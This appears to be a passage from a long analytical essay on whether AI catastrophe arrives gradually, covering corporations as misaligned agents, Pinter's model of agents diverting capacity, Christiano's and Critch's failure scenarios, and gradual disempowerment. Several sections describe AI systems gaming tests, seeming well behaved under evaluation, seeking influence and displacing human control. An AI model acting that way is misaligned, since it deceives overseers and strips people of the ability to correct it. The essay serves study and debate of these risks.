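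Toyota is a good example of superhuman ability, since no single person could design and build a modern car. Weyl's example was kaizen, the Japanese system of continuous improvement that Toyota made famous. Managers give workers on the line a few well-chosen facts about the whole process, and the workers use them to improve their own step. A firm can do many more things at once than a person can, but extra people help much less with a problem that one mind has to grasp as a whole. For example, in 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on their moves online. Toyota falls far short of a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, and superhuman ability is the weakest of the argument's premises.

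Stross uses Uber as an example of a company resisting correction. Uber had spread for eight years, subsidising its drivers to undercut rivals, before the European Court of Justice ruled in December 2017 that it was a taxi service and not just an app. Stross remarked that taxi drivers can go hungry in that time. He calls this delay regulatory lag and distinguishes it from regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its own regulator, often because few outsiders understand the technology. But he also credits regulation with making cars much safer since the 1950s, when seat belts weren't standard. Firms delay correction and sometimes prevent it, but people have corrected them many times.

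Volkswagen is the clearest case of a company shifting harm onto others. In 2015 American regulators revealed that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which people nearby breathed in. Schmachtenberger blames limited liability for behaviour like this, because the company pays a fine and the people who made the decision pay nothing. That is only partly true of Volkswagen. Its penalties and settlements came to more than $30 billion, and American courts also sent two of its employees to prison, though by then the cars had been polluting for years.

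So firms often are misaligned, but calling them superintelligences overstates both how clever they are and how hard they are to stop.

### What a resemblance can prove

Besides criticising firms, Chiang wrote that Silicon Valley's capitalists had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". He thought their fear of AI was probably genuine, but that it reflected their own habits and wasn't evidence of a real threat.

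The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied in January 2018 on the blog Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted that corporations resemble a misaligned superintelligence. Facebook's employees know that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a superintelligence might be in the same position. He denied that this resemblance makes corporations the real superintelligences or shows that an artificial one will never be built. Fusion power plants would work much like stars, yet nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion plants and engineers will never build one. Nor did he think Silicon Valley's bad behavior was evidence about the risk from AI, just as Hollywood's is no evidence about the climate, even though its celebrities warn about global warming. Alexander added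 that the worry about AI began with Bostrom, at Oxford, and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that technology billionaires took it up later.

Some commenters on the post defended Chiang. One, komponisto, said the essay was "really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang claims that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires think AI is, which leaves open whether AI is dangerous too. Another commenter, yodelyak, argued that the most likely builders of a very powerful AI are companies that put money first, so a less ruthless capitalism would also make AI safer.

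This defence fits most of the essay, including its closing call for companies to rethink how they practise capitalism. But Chiang also wrote that he wasn't worried about a superintelligent AI "waking up". He later told Billy Perrigo, in *Ted Chiang*, a profile for *Time*, that it was "just jarring" to hear people discuss self-improving computers as a real prospect.

The essay also argues that a machine clever enough to outwit humanity ought to be clever enough to question its goal. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis denies this, and Chiang's account of firms supports Bostrom. If a corporation can carry on doing harm even when it is full of people who understand that harm, a system can contain insight without acting on it. Alexander was right that the resemblance gives no reason to dismiss the danger from AI, and Chiang's criticism of capitalism doesn't depend on dismissing it.

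In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace uses the comparison to test the standard argument for AI risk, replacing "AI system" with "corporation" throughout. In this version, corporations are goal-directed, nobody knows how to give them goals that fully match human values, and they are more capable than individuals, so they can be expected to take control of the future and ruin it. Few people believe that conclusion. Grace infers that the argument "proves too much" unless it includes whatever makes corporations less dangerous than AI. The essay's possible reasons are that corporations consist of people, who can rein them in, and that they are not smart or coherent enough to take control.

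Someone who thinks the catastrophe has already begun could reply that corporations are slowly ruining the future. Either way, the answer depends on what restrains firms and whether those restraints will last.

### What restrains a firm, and what AI removes

Every order in a traditional company passes through somebody who can refuse it, delay it or report it to a journalist. Of the restraints on corporations, this is the one AI removes most directly. Stross pointed out that corporations relied entirely on human employees for their first century and a half, but were now automating their processes faster and faster. When software does the work, a harmful order may reach nobody who would object. Developers can train a model to refuse such orders, but another company decides whether to do so.

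Firms have also been slow, which gives legislators time to react, though not always enough. By the time European rules on cookie notices arrived in 2011, websites could already track visitors by other means. Stross expected the law to do even worse against "true AIs". Financial trading shows the effect of speed. As Schmachtenberger says, a person without AI tools can no longer compete in high-speed trading.

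Firms need people as workers and as customers. AI reduces the need for workers first, and the gradual disempowerment argument is about what happens to people once institutions no longer need them. Human customers are harder to do without, although firms can sell to each other.

The incoherence that Grace mentions restrains companies, a benefit people rarely consider. Departments compete for budgets, managers hide bad news, and a new chief executive reverses the last one's plans. A company that ran on thousands of copies of one model might have much less of this incoherence.

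AI has weakened the law's power to end a firm less than it has weakened other checks on corporations. In 1911 the US Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil, which had dominated American oil refining, into 34 companies. A company run by AI would still need a legal registration, a bank account and computers in some country. Most firms don't last long anyway. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 share index fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20.

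But when a firm dies, its competitors take its customers, and the firms that made money survive. Schmachtenberger's claim about the economy is therefore harder to answer than Stross's claim about companies, because no court can dissolve the market. Schmachtenberger notes that a government can stop loggers from cutting down a national forest because it has more force than they do. Nobody has that kind of power over countries racing each other to build AI.

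### Changing the economy's target

If the economy is misaligned, aligning AI software won't be enough. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that societies first have to align the economy with human wellbeing and the environment. They fear that an AI that companies develop for the sake of endless growth would learn to pursue growth itself and might treat people as resources for its own expansion.

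Their remedy comes from post-growth economics, which rejects rising GDP as a goal for wealthy countries. They would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means reaching a sufficient level of several things that cannot substitute for one another, without pushing any to an extreme. The levels would come from Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a diagram with a minimum for social needs such as health and education and a maximum for environmental pressures. They would also cap the resources data centres use, favour AI tools over autonomous agents, and turn the core AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits or an international institution modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

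Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's hypothetical feed shows how satisficing might reduce the damage from an incomplete list of goals. The ranker that maximised revenue and engagement quality used the full limit of 100. One that stopped when those two reached 5 would use only 50, leaving enough for diversity and well-being to reach 5 as well. Nothing would make the ranker supply them, though, unless the designers had also set minimum levels for them.

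The proposals for business are more doubtful. O'Neill and colleagues cite research suggesting that cooperatives and non-profits serve people's needs better than companies owned by shareholders. But Schmachtenberger points out that OpenAI began as a non-profit devoted to safety and ended up in a commercial race. He also gives an example with no profit motive, in which a United Nations programme whose budget depends on how many people it feeds can raise that number with fertilisers that create dead zones in the sea. If the problem is narrow targets, as he believes, removing profit would leave many other such targets in place. A country that adopted post-growth policies on its own might also fall behind its rivals.

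### When prices restrain AI agents

Economists usually expect competition to punish waste, and an AI agent that neglects its work is wasteful. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, examines whether market prices could discipline such agents.

In Pinter's model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity $A$. The agent puts an amount $a$ into useful work and diverts the rest, $b$, to something its owner doesn't want, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem. It chooses the split that maximises

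$$m\,\Pi(a) + \psi \log\left(1 + \frac{b}{b_0}\right)$$

$\Pi(a)$ is the firm's profit and $m$ is the share of it that people can expect to keep. The second term is the agent's proxy score. $\psi$ measures how much the agent cares about that score, and $b_0$ controls how quickly further diversion becomes less rewarding.

Prices restrain the agent through wages. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms have less useful AI for their staff to work with, so they want fewer staff and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives the agent a reason to divert less because it places some value on profit. This restraint is odd because it works by cutting people's pay, and it requires that firms still need workers. In a model without labour, the wage effect would vanish, but useful AI would still become more valuable as it grew scarcer.

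A second force pushes the other way. Pinter assumes that diversion anywhere raises the probability $q$ of a disaster that hits all firms:

$$q = 1 - e^{-\xi X}, \qquad m = 1 - (1-\rho)\,q$$

$X$ is total diversion, $\xi$ is how sensitive the risk is to it, and $\rho$ is the fraction of output that survives the disaster. As $X$ rises, $m$ falls and useful work becomes less rewarding. The proxy score stays the same, because passing today's test doesn't depend on the firm's later income. So agents divert more, which raises the risk again.

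In one illustrative example, where a disaster destroys 99% of output, the same economy can settle with agents diverting either about 3% or about 87% of capacity. The probability of disaster is roughly 14% in the first case and 99% in the second. The agents have identical objectives in both cases, but profit is worth working for only if they expect little diversion. A third equilibrium, at about 35%, is unstable.

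Pinter then varies $\psi$, the agents' attachment to the proxy. When $\psi$ is no higher than 0.020, agents can divert nothing, so an agent can have a misaligned objective and never act on it. But a high-diversion outcome is also possible from about 0.017, and above about 0.027 it is the only possible outcome. An economy could therefore look well behaved even though a small change in its agents, or just in what they expect of each other, would move it to the high-diversion outcome. The model doesn't describe how such a shift would happen, and the loss isn't permanent, because in a version that runs over many periods people gradually rebuild their AI capacity after a disaster.

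Owners in the model also tend to buy too much AI, because each ignores its own small effect on wages and on the shared risk. A small coordinated cut in capacity can therefore leave people better off, although in an example with two industries, expanding capacity in one of them helps instead. Spending more on checking the agents doesn't always help, because it puts more AI to useful work, which raises wages and makes further useful work less profitable. Moving money from new capacity to checking works better.

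Pinter asked four AI models for rough estimates of realistic numbers. Their 12 central answers imply that agents divert between 1% and 7% of capacity, with a probability of disaster of at most 1.3% and no second, worse equilibrium. Two of the 36 further scenarios they supplied gave probabilities of disaster of about 68% and 83%. These figures rest on the AI models' guesses about how AI agents behave, and the low diversion is mostly an assumption the models supplied. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert.

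The model addresses a different complaint from the one Chiang and O'Neill and colleagues make. In the model, an agent is well behaved when it earns profit for its owner, and that profit counts as a benefit to people. An agent that wrote Volkswagen's test-detecting software on the company's orders would therefore count as doing useful work.

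## The case that catastrophe arrives by accumulation

In *What failure looks like* (2019), published seven years before Pinter's paper, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a catastrophe in which AI systems earn money for their owners and do well by most other measures. He presented this as more realistic than the usual story of a malicious AI that takes its creators by surprise.

### Better at whatever people can measure

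Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. In Christiano's example, someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep those that work. There is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because the answer depends on what kind of society he wants and whether Alice would help to create it. Christiano also says it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than to help them live good lives.

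Institutions already favour goals they can measure. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can try enormous numbers of strategies and keep whatever raises the score. In Christiano's story, companies keep earning profits, but increasingly by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures and pressuring people who complain. Investors try to do good with their money, and their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

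People could fix the targets, as YouTube did when it stopped ranking videos by clicks. Christiano expects this to work for a while, until the system becomes too complicated for anyone to repair by reasoning about it. People then hand the repairs to more software that learns by trial and error, which needs a measurable target of its own. Some countries slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano said that people would eventually be unable to reverse the changes. By then AI systems would be doing almost everything in the world, and they wouldn't want a reversal.

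There may never be a day when people agree that a gradual catastrophe has happened. They would get richer for a time, and informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this scenario "going out with a whimper". He set it in the future, and his essay describes people who think and talk about the future they want as "a powerful force" today.

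Christiano also described a faster ending, in which a war or a cyberattack could set off a chain of failures from which people couldn't recover, once society depended on many influence-seeking programs. Training keeps whichever programs score well, and an influence-seeking program would score well because good performance earns it more responsibility. Testing for good behaviour would favour programs that were good at seeming well behaved. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking programs. Engineers improve a system in small steps, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it was sophisticated enough to seek influence.

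The slow version depends on the gap between measurable goals and other goals being much larger for machine learning than it has been for people and their institutions. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the argument this way and questions whether the outcome is likely enough to worry about, though it doesn't claim to offer a decisive objection. Chatbots have since narrowed the gap in one respect, because they learn from people's ratings and so can get better at things that nobody knows how to count, such as explaining an idea clearly. But approval is a measurable target too, as shown by the therapy chatbot that learned to encourage harmful plans.

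### The production web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined how humans might someday lose control of an economy. In his scenario, competing technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it. Highly automated firms in construction, materials and utilities increasingly trade with one another and with robotic factories that can build almost anything. This "production web" eventually needs nothing from companies outside it. Most of its human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

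People benefit at first, because the web sells them huge quantities of cheap goods. The low prices make the firms hard to challenge in court, since cases under American competition law mostly depend on whether consumers are worse off. The firms switch to digital currencies, which leave regulators with little to audit. By the time people are certain that the web's aims threaten them, its facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The web then uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until nobody can survive.

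Nobody in the story plans this. Critch calls it a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A group walking to a restaurant is a harmless example. If one person stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and that person catches up.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do. In another version, banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on how the firms' plans will benefit society. Countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but by then doing so would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In every version, competition pushes firms to automate, which leads to extinction. Making one company's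 AI safe or closing that company would therefore not be enough to prevent it.

The story doesn't explain why the firms' owners, who also need oxygen, would let this happen. If each firm's AI really served its owners, it would warn them and help them stop. So either the AI systems have stopped serving their owners, which is the ordinary alignment problem, or the owners know about the danger and carry on because their rivals won't stop, as happens in arms races and overfishing. But a handful of governments control most of the world's wealth and military force, and they have managed to avoid nuclear war. They would have at least as strong a reason to agree on how to prevent their own extinction, provided they saw it coming in time.

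### Many small harms and one trigger

Kasirzadeh formulates the idea of a slow catastrophe as the *accumulative* hypothesis: a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's ability to absorb shocks, until some event triggers a collapse from which society can't recover. The conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the *decisive* hypothesis, is that one abrupt event causes the catastrophe.

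| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each causing local disruption |
| Spread | Rapidly through almost every part of society | Through particular clusters of connected systems |
| Development | Accelerates in one direction as the system gains power | Disruptions build up and interact, and recovery gets harder |

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs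 that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation have left them too distrustful to cooperate. AI systems in hospitals and communications networks begin to fail under the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

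To illustrate accumulation with invented numbers, suppose a society can survive any shock smaller than 10. AI harms lower that limit by 1 point a year, and repairs raise it by 0.6. After 15 years the limit is 4, and a shock of 5 causes the society to collapse. Historians might blame the shock, but the society would have survived it without the earlier harms. If repairs had added back a full point each year, the limit would have stayed at 10. The argument therefore depends on AI damaging society faster than people repair it, and Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate.

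The philosopher Adam Bales has proposed a related threat model based on "polycrisis", a term for several crises that make one another worse. In his model too, harms that people could manage one at a time might together overwhelm them.

One objection Kasirzadeh considers is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. The reply is that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. Kasirzadeh cites Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains around the world. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but weaker evidence that people couldn't recover from them, since most economies did recover, partly because scientists and manufacturers in different countries could share vaccines. The 2040 scenario has the same weakness. It describes in detail how things fall apart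 but barely explains why the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make the collapse existential.

The other objection is that the hypothesis is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is realistic, and that the paperclip maximiser is simple because it leaves out how AI interacts with society. Researchers could look for early warning signs and run simulations. This is a reasonable research programme, but Kasirzadeh leaves others to set the critical thresholds. Without them, nobody can use the hypothesis to tell whether society is halfway to collapse or in a temporary decline. The hypothesis therefore can't support the claim that the catastrophe has begun, and Kasirzadeh doesn't claim that it has.

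### Present AI as a risk factor

A more modest argument is that AI that already exists can make other existential catastrophes more likely, even if nobody ever builds an AI with human-level general intelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes this and describes several ways it could happen, most of them through changes in power.

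Rivalry between countries is one route to catastrophe. If the United States and China believe they are in an AI arms race, they may cooperate less, neglect safety and invest in autonomous weapons, and war between them becomes more likely. The power of companies is another route. In 2021, when Australia planned to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that the annual revenue of Google's parent company, $183 billion, would put it 54th in a list of countries by GDP. This comparison overstates the company's size, because GDP counts only the value a country adds, while revenue also covers what a company spends on supplies. But the dispute in Australia shows that a platform can put real pressure on a government. AI surveillance, meanwhile, gives governments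 more power over their citizens.

These effects are the most current of any in this debate, but they support the weakest conclusion. Suppose AI-driven rivalry doubles the chance of a nuclear war this decade from 1% to 2%. That would be terrible, but there would still be a 98% chance of no war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also focus mainly on how AI could increase existential risk. They say that AI could help people deal with other dangers and that they didn't try to work out the net effect. Their paper therefore gives a reason to think that AI is already a risk factor in some respects, but it doesn't show whether AI makes humanity less safe overall.

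### When institutions stop needing people

The fullest argument for a slow catastrophe comes from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*. It doesn't need a trigger or even an AI that disobeys its instructions. It has six steps:

1. People shape large systems such as economies and governments, which in turn shape the future. These systems are "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that this will last.
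2. Two things keep them aligned. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also need human labour and thought in order to work.
3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both of these influences weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
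5. The systems affect one another, so misalignment in one can spread, as when a company uses its wealth to change the law.
6. If the systems drift far enough, especially together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence what happens. They might not even be able to keep themselves alive.

Kulveit and colleagues say such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The second step of their argument is the most original. People notice the power of votes and boycotts, but they rarely notice how much power they have because institutions can't run without them. A dictator needs soldiers who will obey, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes needs citizens who are healthy and educated enough to earn money.

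The economy depends on people as both workers and consumers. About 60% of American GDP goes to pay for labour, a share Kulveit and colleagues describe as remarkably stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. These figures add up to more than 100% because the first divides GDP by who receives the income and the second by who does the spending. Firms pay people to make things, and people spend most of that money on things they want. If AI does the work instead, wages shrink, and unless governments redistribute income on an unprecedented scale, people's influence over what the economy produces shrinks too.

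This could happen while people get richer. An economy might produce 100 units a year and pay 60 of them in wages. If AI then raises output to 1,000 and wages to 100, workers can buy two thirds more than before, but their share of the economy falls from 60% to 10%, and most production serves somebody or something else. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. In a simplified model in their paper, wages rise at first and collapse shortly before full automation, so rising wages wouldn't prove that workers are safe.

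Owning shares might not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English aristocracy, who owned most of the land when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

Their argument about culture is similar. Harmful ideas have always needed living people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, that limit disappears. Their small early example is Sydney, an emotional and manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts became training data, and later a few lines of prompting were enough to make an unrelated model behave like Sydney. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it so easily.

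For governments, the best evidence comes from countries that live on oil revenue, which political scientists call "rentier states". Their rulers depend less on taxes, so they can more easily ignore their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might be in the same position, and could also use AI to detect and prevent protests before they grew. But Norway became rich from oil without becoming a dictatorship, probably because it was already a stable democracy when it found the oil. Good institutions can apparently survive when a government depends less on taxpayers, although Norway's government still depended on its citizens for nearly everything else.

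Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to correct another can move the problem to the second system. If AI takes people's jobs, for example, the state could pay everyone an income. But citizens who once supported the government with their taxes would then depend on it for money, just as it stopped needing them. Similarly, they argue that having governments protect culture would give governments power over what people think.

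Kulveit and colleagues say that some of the incentives to hand over power are already at work. AI companies push against regulation, states compete to develop AI, and some people try to make relationships with chatbots more acceptable. But the labour share they cite doesn't suggest that much power has been handed over. Some measures for American businesses show a decline since about 2000, but it began long before chatbots and is far from a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues also say that it is "currently possible to intervene". Even the very pessimistic forecast they quote, which Critch made in 2024, put the loss of control in the future. He gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, and placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

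### Whether institutions are aligned today

Someone who thinks the catastrophe is already under way can dispute the first of the six steps. If institutions stopped serving people before AI arrived, AI would be speeding up an old decline, and people would be less able to stop it because they would need those same institutions to do so. The evidence for an earlier decline comes mostly from the United States and concerns schools, the media and political influence.

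In an international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Children's progress at school had begun to slow years before the pandemic. Thomas Kane, an economist at Harvard, links the slowdown to the end of strict accountability based on test scores, which a 2015 law replaced with looser rules. The slowdown may show that schools got worse, but it doesn't fit the theory of misaligned optimisation well, because test scores are a proxy objective and, on Kane's account, pupils did worse after the government stopped pushing schools so hard to raise them.

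The media fit the theory better. Until 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and give time to opposing views. After regulators abolished it, partisan talk shows became very profitable. A 1996 law then made it easier for a few companies to buy many stations. Broadcasters had more freedom to pursue audience size, which is a proxy for being worth listening to. But nobody knows how much keeping the rule would have helped. It applied to broadcasters that used the public airwaves, and it almost certainly wouldn't have covered social media.

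The strongest evidence is about political influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with the opinions of average citizens, wealthy people and interest groups. They found that average citizens had almost no independent influence on government policy after accounting for the views of the other two groups. If that is right, voting, one of the main ways people deliberately steer institutions, was already weak a generation ago.

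Branham, Soroka and Wlezien drew a milder conclusion from the same data. They found that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. So average citizens often got what they wanted, though perhaps because richer people wanted it too. This kind of alignment lasts only as long as the two groups' interests overlap.

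Kulveit and colleagues can accept most of this. They say in a footnote that they don't claim institutions are just or satisfy people completely or in every case, and they describe how the tobacco industry spent decades influencing governments and culture against the public interest. They are comparing today's world with one in which institutions don't need people at all, and by that standard a country where supermarkets are full and governments lose elections is fairly aligned. The weakness of their position is that they give no measure of "fairly". They admit that alignment is hard to measure in many of these systems, and they propose indicators such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of popular culture that people still create.

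The evidence from schools, media and politics therefore casts some doubt on the first step but doesn't overturn it. It shows institutions doing worse by some standards in one country, mostly for reasons that have little to do with AI. It doesn't show that the loss is permanent, since reading scores can recover and a new law can restore an old rule. But it suggests that people may respond to AI more slowly than they would with healthier institutions. In the invented example of the society with a limit of 10, the society would start at 8 or repair damage more slowly.

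### Resistance and reversal

The sociological objection is that people in these scenarios resist too little. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, examines Kasirzadeh's hypothesis and gradual disempowerment and argues that both include only feedback that makes the danger worse, and omit the possibility that growing harm makes people organise and push back. Jedlička attributes this omission to technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

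Major technological changes have usually met with resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have already gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt its training data, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit its use. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled and may be better at organising than the Luddites were. Jedlička expects two political blocs to form: people whose living depends on AI, and people who have lost their jobs or autonomy to it.

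Stronger protection for workers in the European Union may also soften the effects of job losses, and the Chinese government can control how companies use AI more tightly than the American government can. Jedlička therefore doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues fear. People may also prevent a disaster because it was predicted. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to change how AI develops.

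The scenarios contain some corrective feedback as well as reinforcing feedback. Kasirzadeh draws the accumulative path as a zigzag to allow for temporary recoveries, and mentions a threshold beyond which corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. In Kasirzadeh's account of surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds by watching them more closely. Christiano expects popular movements for reform, and Critch's story includes regulation and demands for a shutdown. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but think AI could help governments prevent it.

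People in the scenarios resist, but they fail. Jedlička is right that this failure needs more argument than it gets. A commenter on Kulveit's post *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* similarly wrote that people are usually short-sighted but do sometimes "consider the consequences and act against local incentives". In the invented example, repairs stay at 0.6 points a year however bad things get. If people doubled their effort once the limit fell to 7, they would add back 1.2 points a year against a loss of 1, and the decline would reverse long before the fatal shock.

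Resistance can also do harm. Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could turn violent within or between countries, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order or even permanently settle a society's path. Jedlička also accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. A future with civil wars over AI is less smooth than the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but not obviously safer.

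The history of resistance also gives some support to both sides. The Luddites failed to stop the machines. Later generations of workers won shorter hours, safer factories and the vote, largely because employers needed them in the factories and governments needed them as soldiers. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI because studios couldn't make enough new programmes without them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that AI will remove the power that comes from being needed. For now, employers still need most of their workers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people can resist effectively while their work still matters, and much less effectively afterwards.

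## The case that "existential" depends on definition and viewpoint

Kulveit and colleagues call a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, even if it kills no one. Other writers use the term more broadly. Some apply it to the loss of judgement or autonomy, some to colonisers' past destruction of other peoples' worlds, and some to the harm AI does now to people with little power. This is claim (d), and it suggests that the two sides may disagree only about the meaning of a word.

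In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a way to check whether a dispute is only about a word. Both sides restate their views without using the disputed word. If they still disagree, and that disagreement was part of the original one, the dispute was about more than the word. Two people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may agree completely about its size and orbit, which leaves them nothing to argue about without the word "planet". But a dispute over whether Oswald killed Kennedy would continue without the word "killed", because the two sides would still disagree about who fired the shots.

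### Losing judgement or autonomy

In July 2023 Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* that the danger is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". People's judgement improves when they make decisions, such as whom to hire or who should get a loan, and gets worse when software decides for them. Recommender systems replace lucky discoveries with predictions. If chatbots write students' essays, teachers lose one of their main ways to teach thinking. Eisikovits expects the species to survive, but with a poorer way of life.

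Suppose Eisikovits and Ord argue about whether AI is already an existential threat. If they had to avoid the word "existential", Eisikovits would say that AI is weakening abilities people consider essential to being human. Ord could accept that and add that this weakening won't kill everyone or permanently destroy most of humanity's potential. Eisikovits doesn't claim that it will, so they would no longer disagree on this point. They might still disagree about whether AI could take over, which Eisikovits dismissed as science fiction because AI carried out specific tasks and couldn't plan the steps towards a larger goal. That disagreement would be about facts, and his reason is much weaker now that AI agents plan and carry out long projects.

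*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) makes a claim that passes the test. Krook imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and acts in their best interests. People let it decide what they eat, whom they date and how they vote, because it chooses better than they do. They lose the skills they no longer practise, and institutions come to prefer the AI's decisions to human ones. Krook compares this to putting all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a court puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. The singer Britney Spears took thirteen years to get out of hers.

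Two of Krook's assumptions conflict. He assumes that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy, and also that at some point it becomes illogical for people to make their own decisions and get worse results. But if autonomy is worth more than any reward, it is logical to keep it however good the machine's decisions are. The argument works better if people give up autonomy in small steps. Letting an assistant choose dinner saves some bother and gives up almost no autonomy, and the same seems true of the next decision. Someone who would never have handed over everything at once could still do it one decision at a time.

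Krook uses the "happy slave" to argue that comfort can't compensate for lost autonomy. Defenders of American slavery said that enslaved people were content, and that food and shelter made up for their captivity. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy". His reply rebuts the claim that enslaved people were happy, but it doesn't address people who really are content under a guardian that gains nothing from them.

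Evidence that people are losing skills is still weak. Krook cites a survey by Microsoft researchers of 319 people who use generative AI at work. Those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking, but the survey didn't test what they could still do without AI. Krook also writes that people might need a long time to recover their skills, which suggests that the loss might not be "irrevocable".

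If the loss proved permanent, Krook's scenario would resemble Bostrom's "false utopia", in which people have permanently lost something essential without noticing. Someone who cares only about how well people's lives go could agree with Krook about every fact and still think the guardianship was a good outcome. The two would disagree about how valuable autonomy is, and would still disagree if they stopped using the disputed term.

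### Peoples whose world has already ended

The standard definitions concern humanity as a whole, which is why Bostrom classes genocide as a local harm. *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018), by the Potawatomi scholar and activist Kyle Whyte, describes how such a loss looks to the people who suffered it. The essay is about climate change and colonialism, not AI. Whyte objects to stories in which a stable world is about to fall into crisis, because many Indigenous peoples have already endured what others dread, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin and forced relocation.

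In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States moved Potawatomi communities from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. They had to adapt to a different climate, and they lost contact with plants and animals that their ancestors had lived among. Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, told Whyte that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species is comparable to its extinction. Whyte also quotes the scholar Larry Gross, who writes that "Indians survived the apocalypse".

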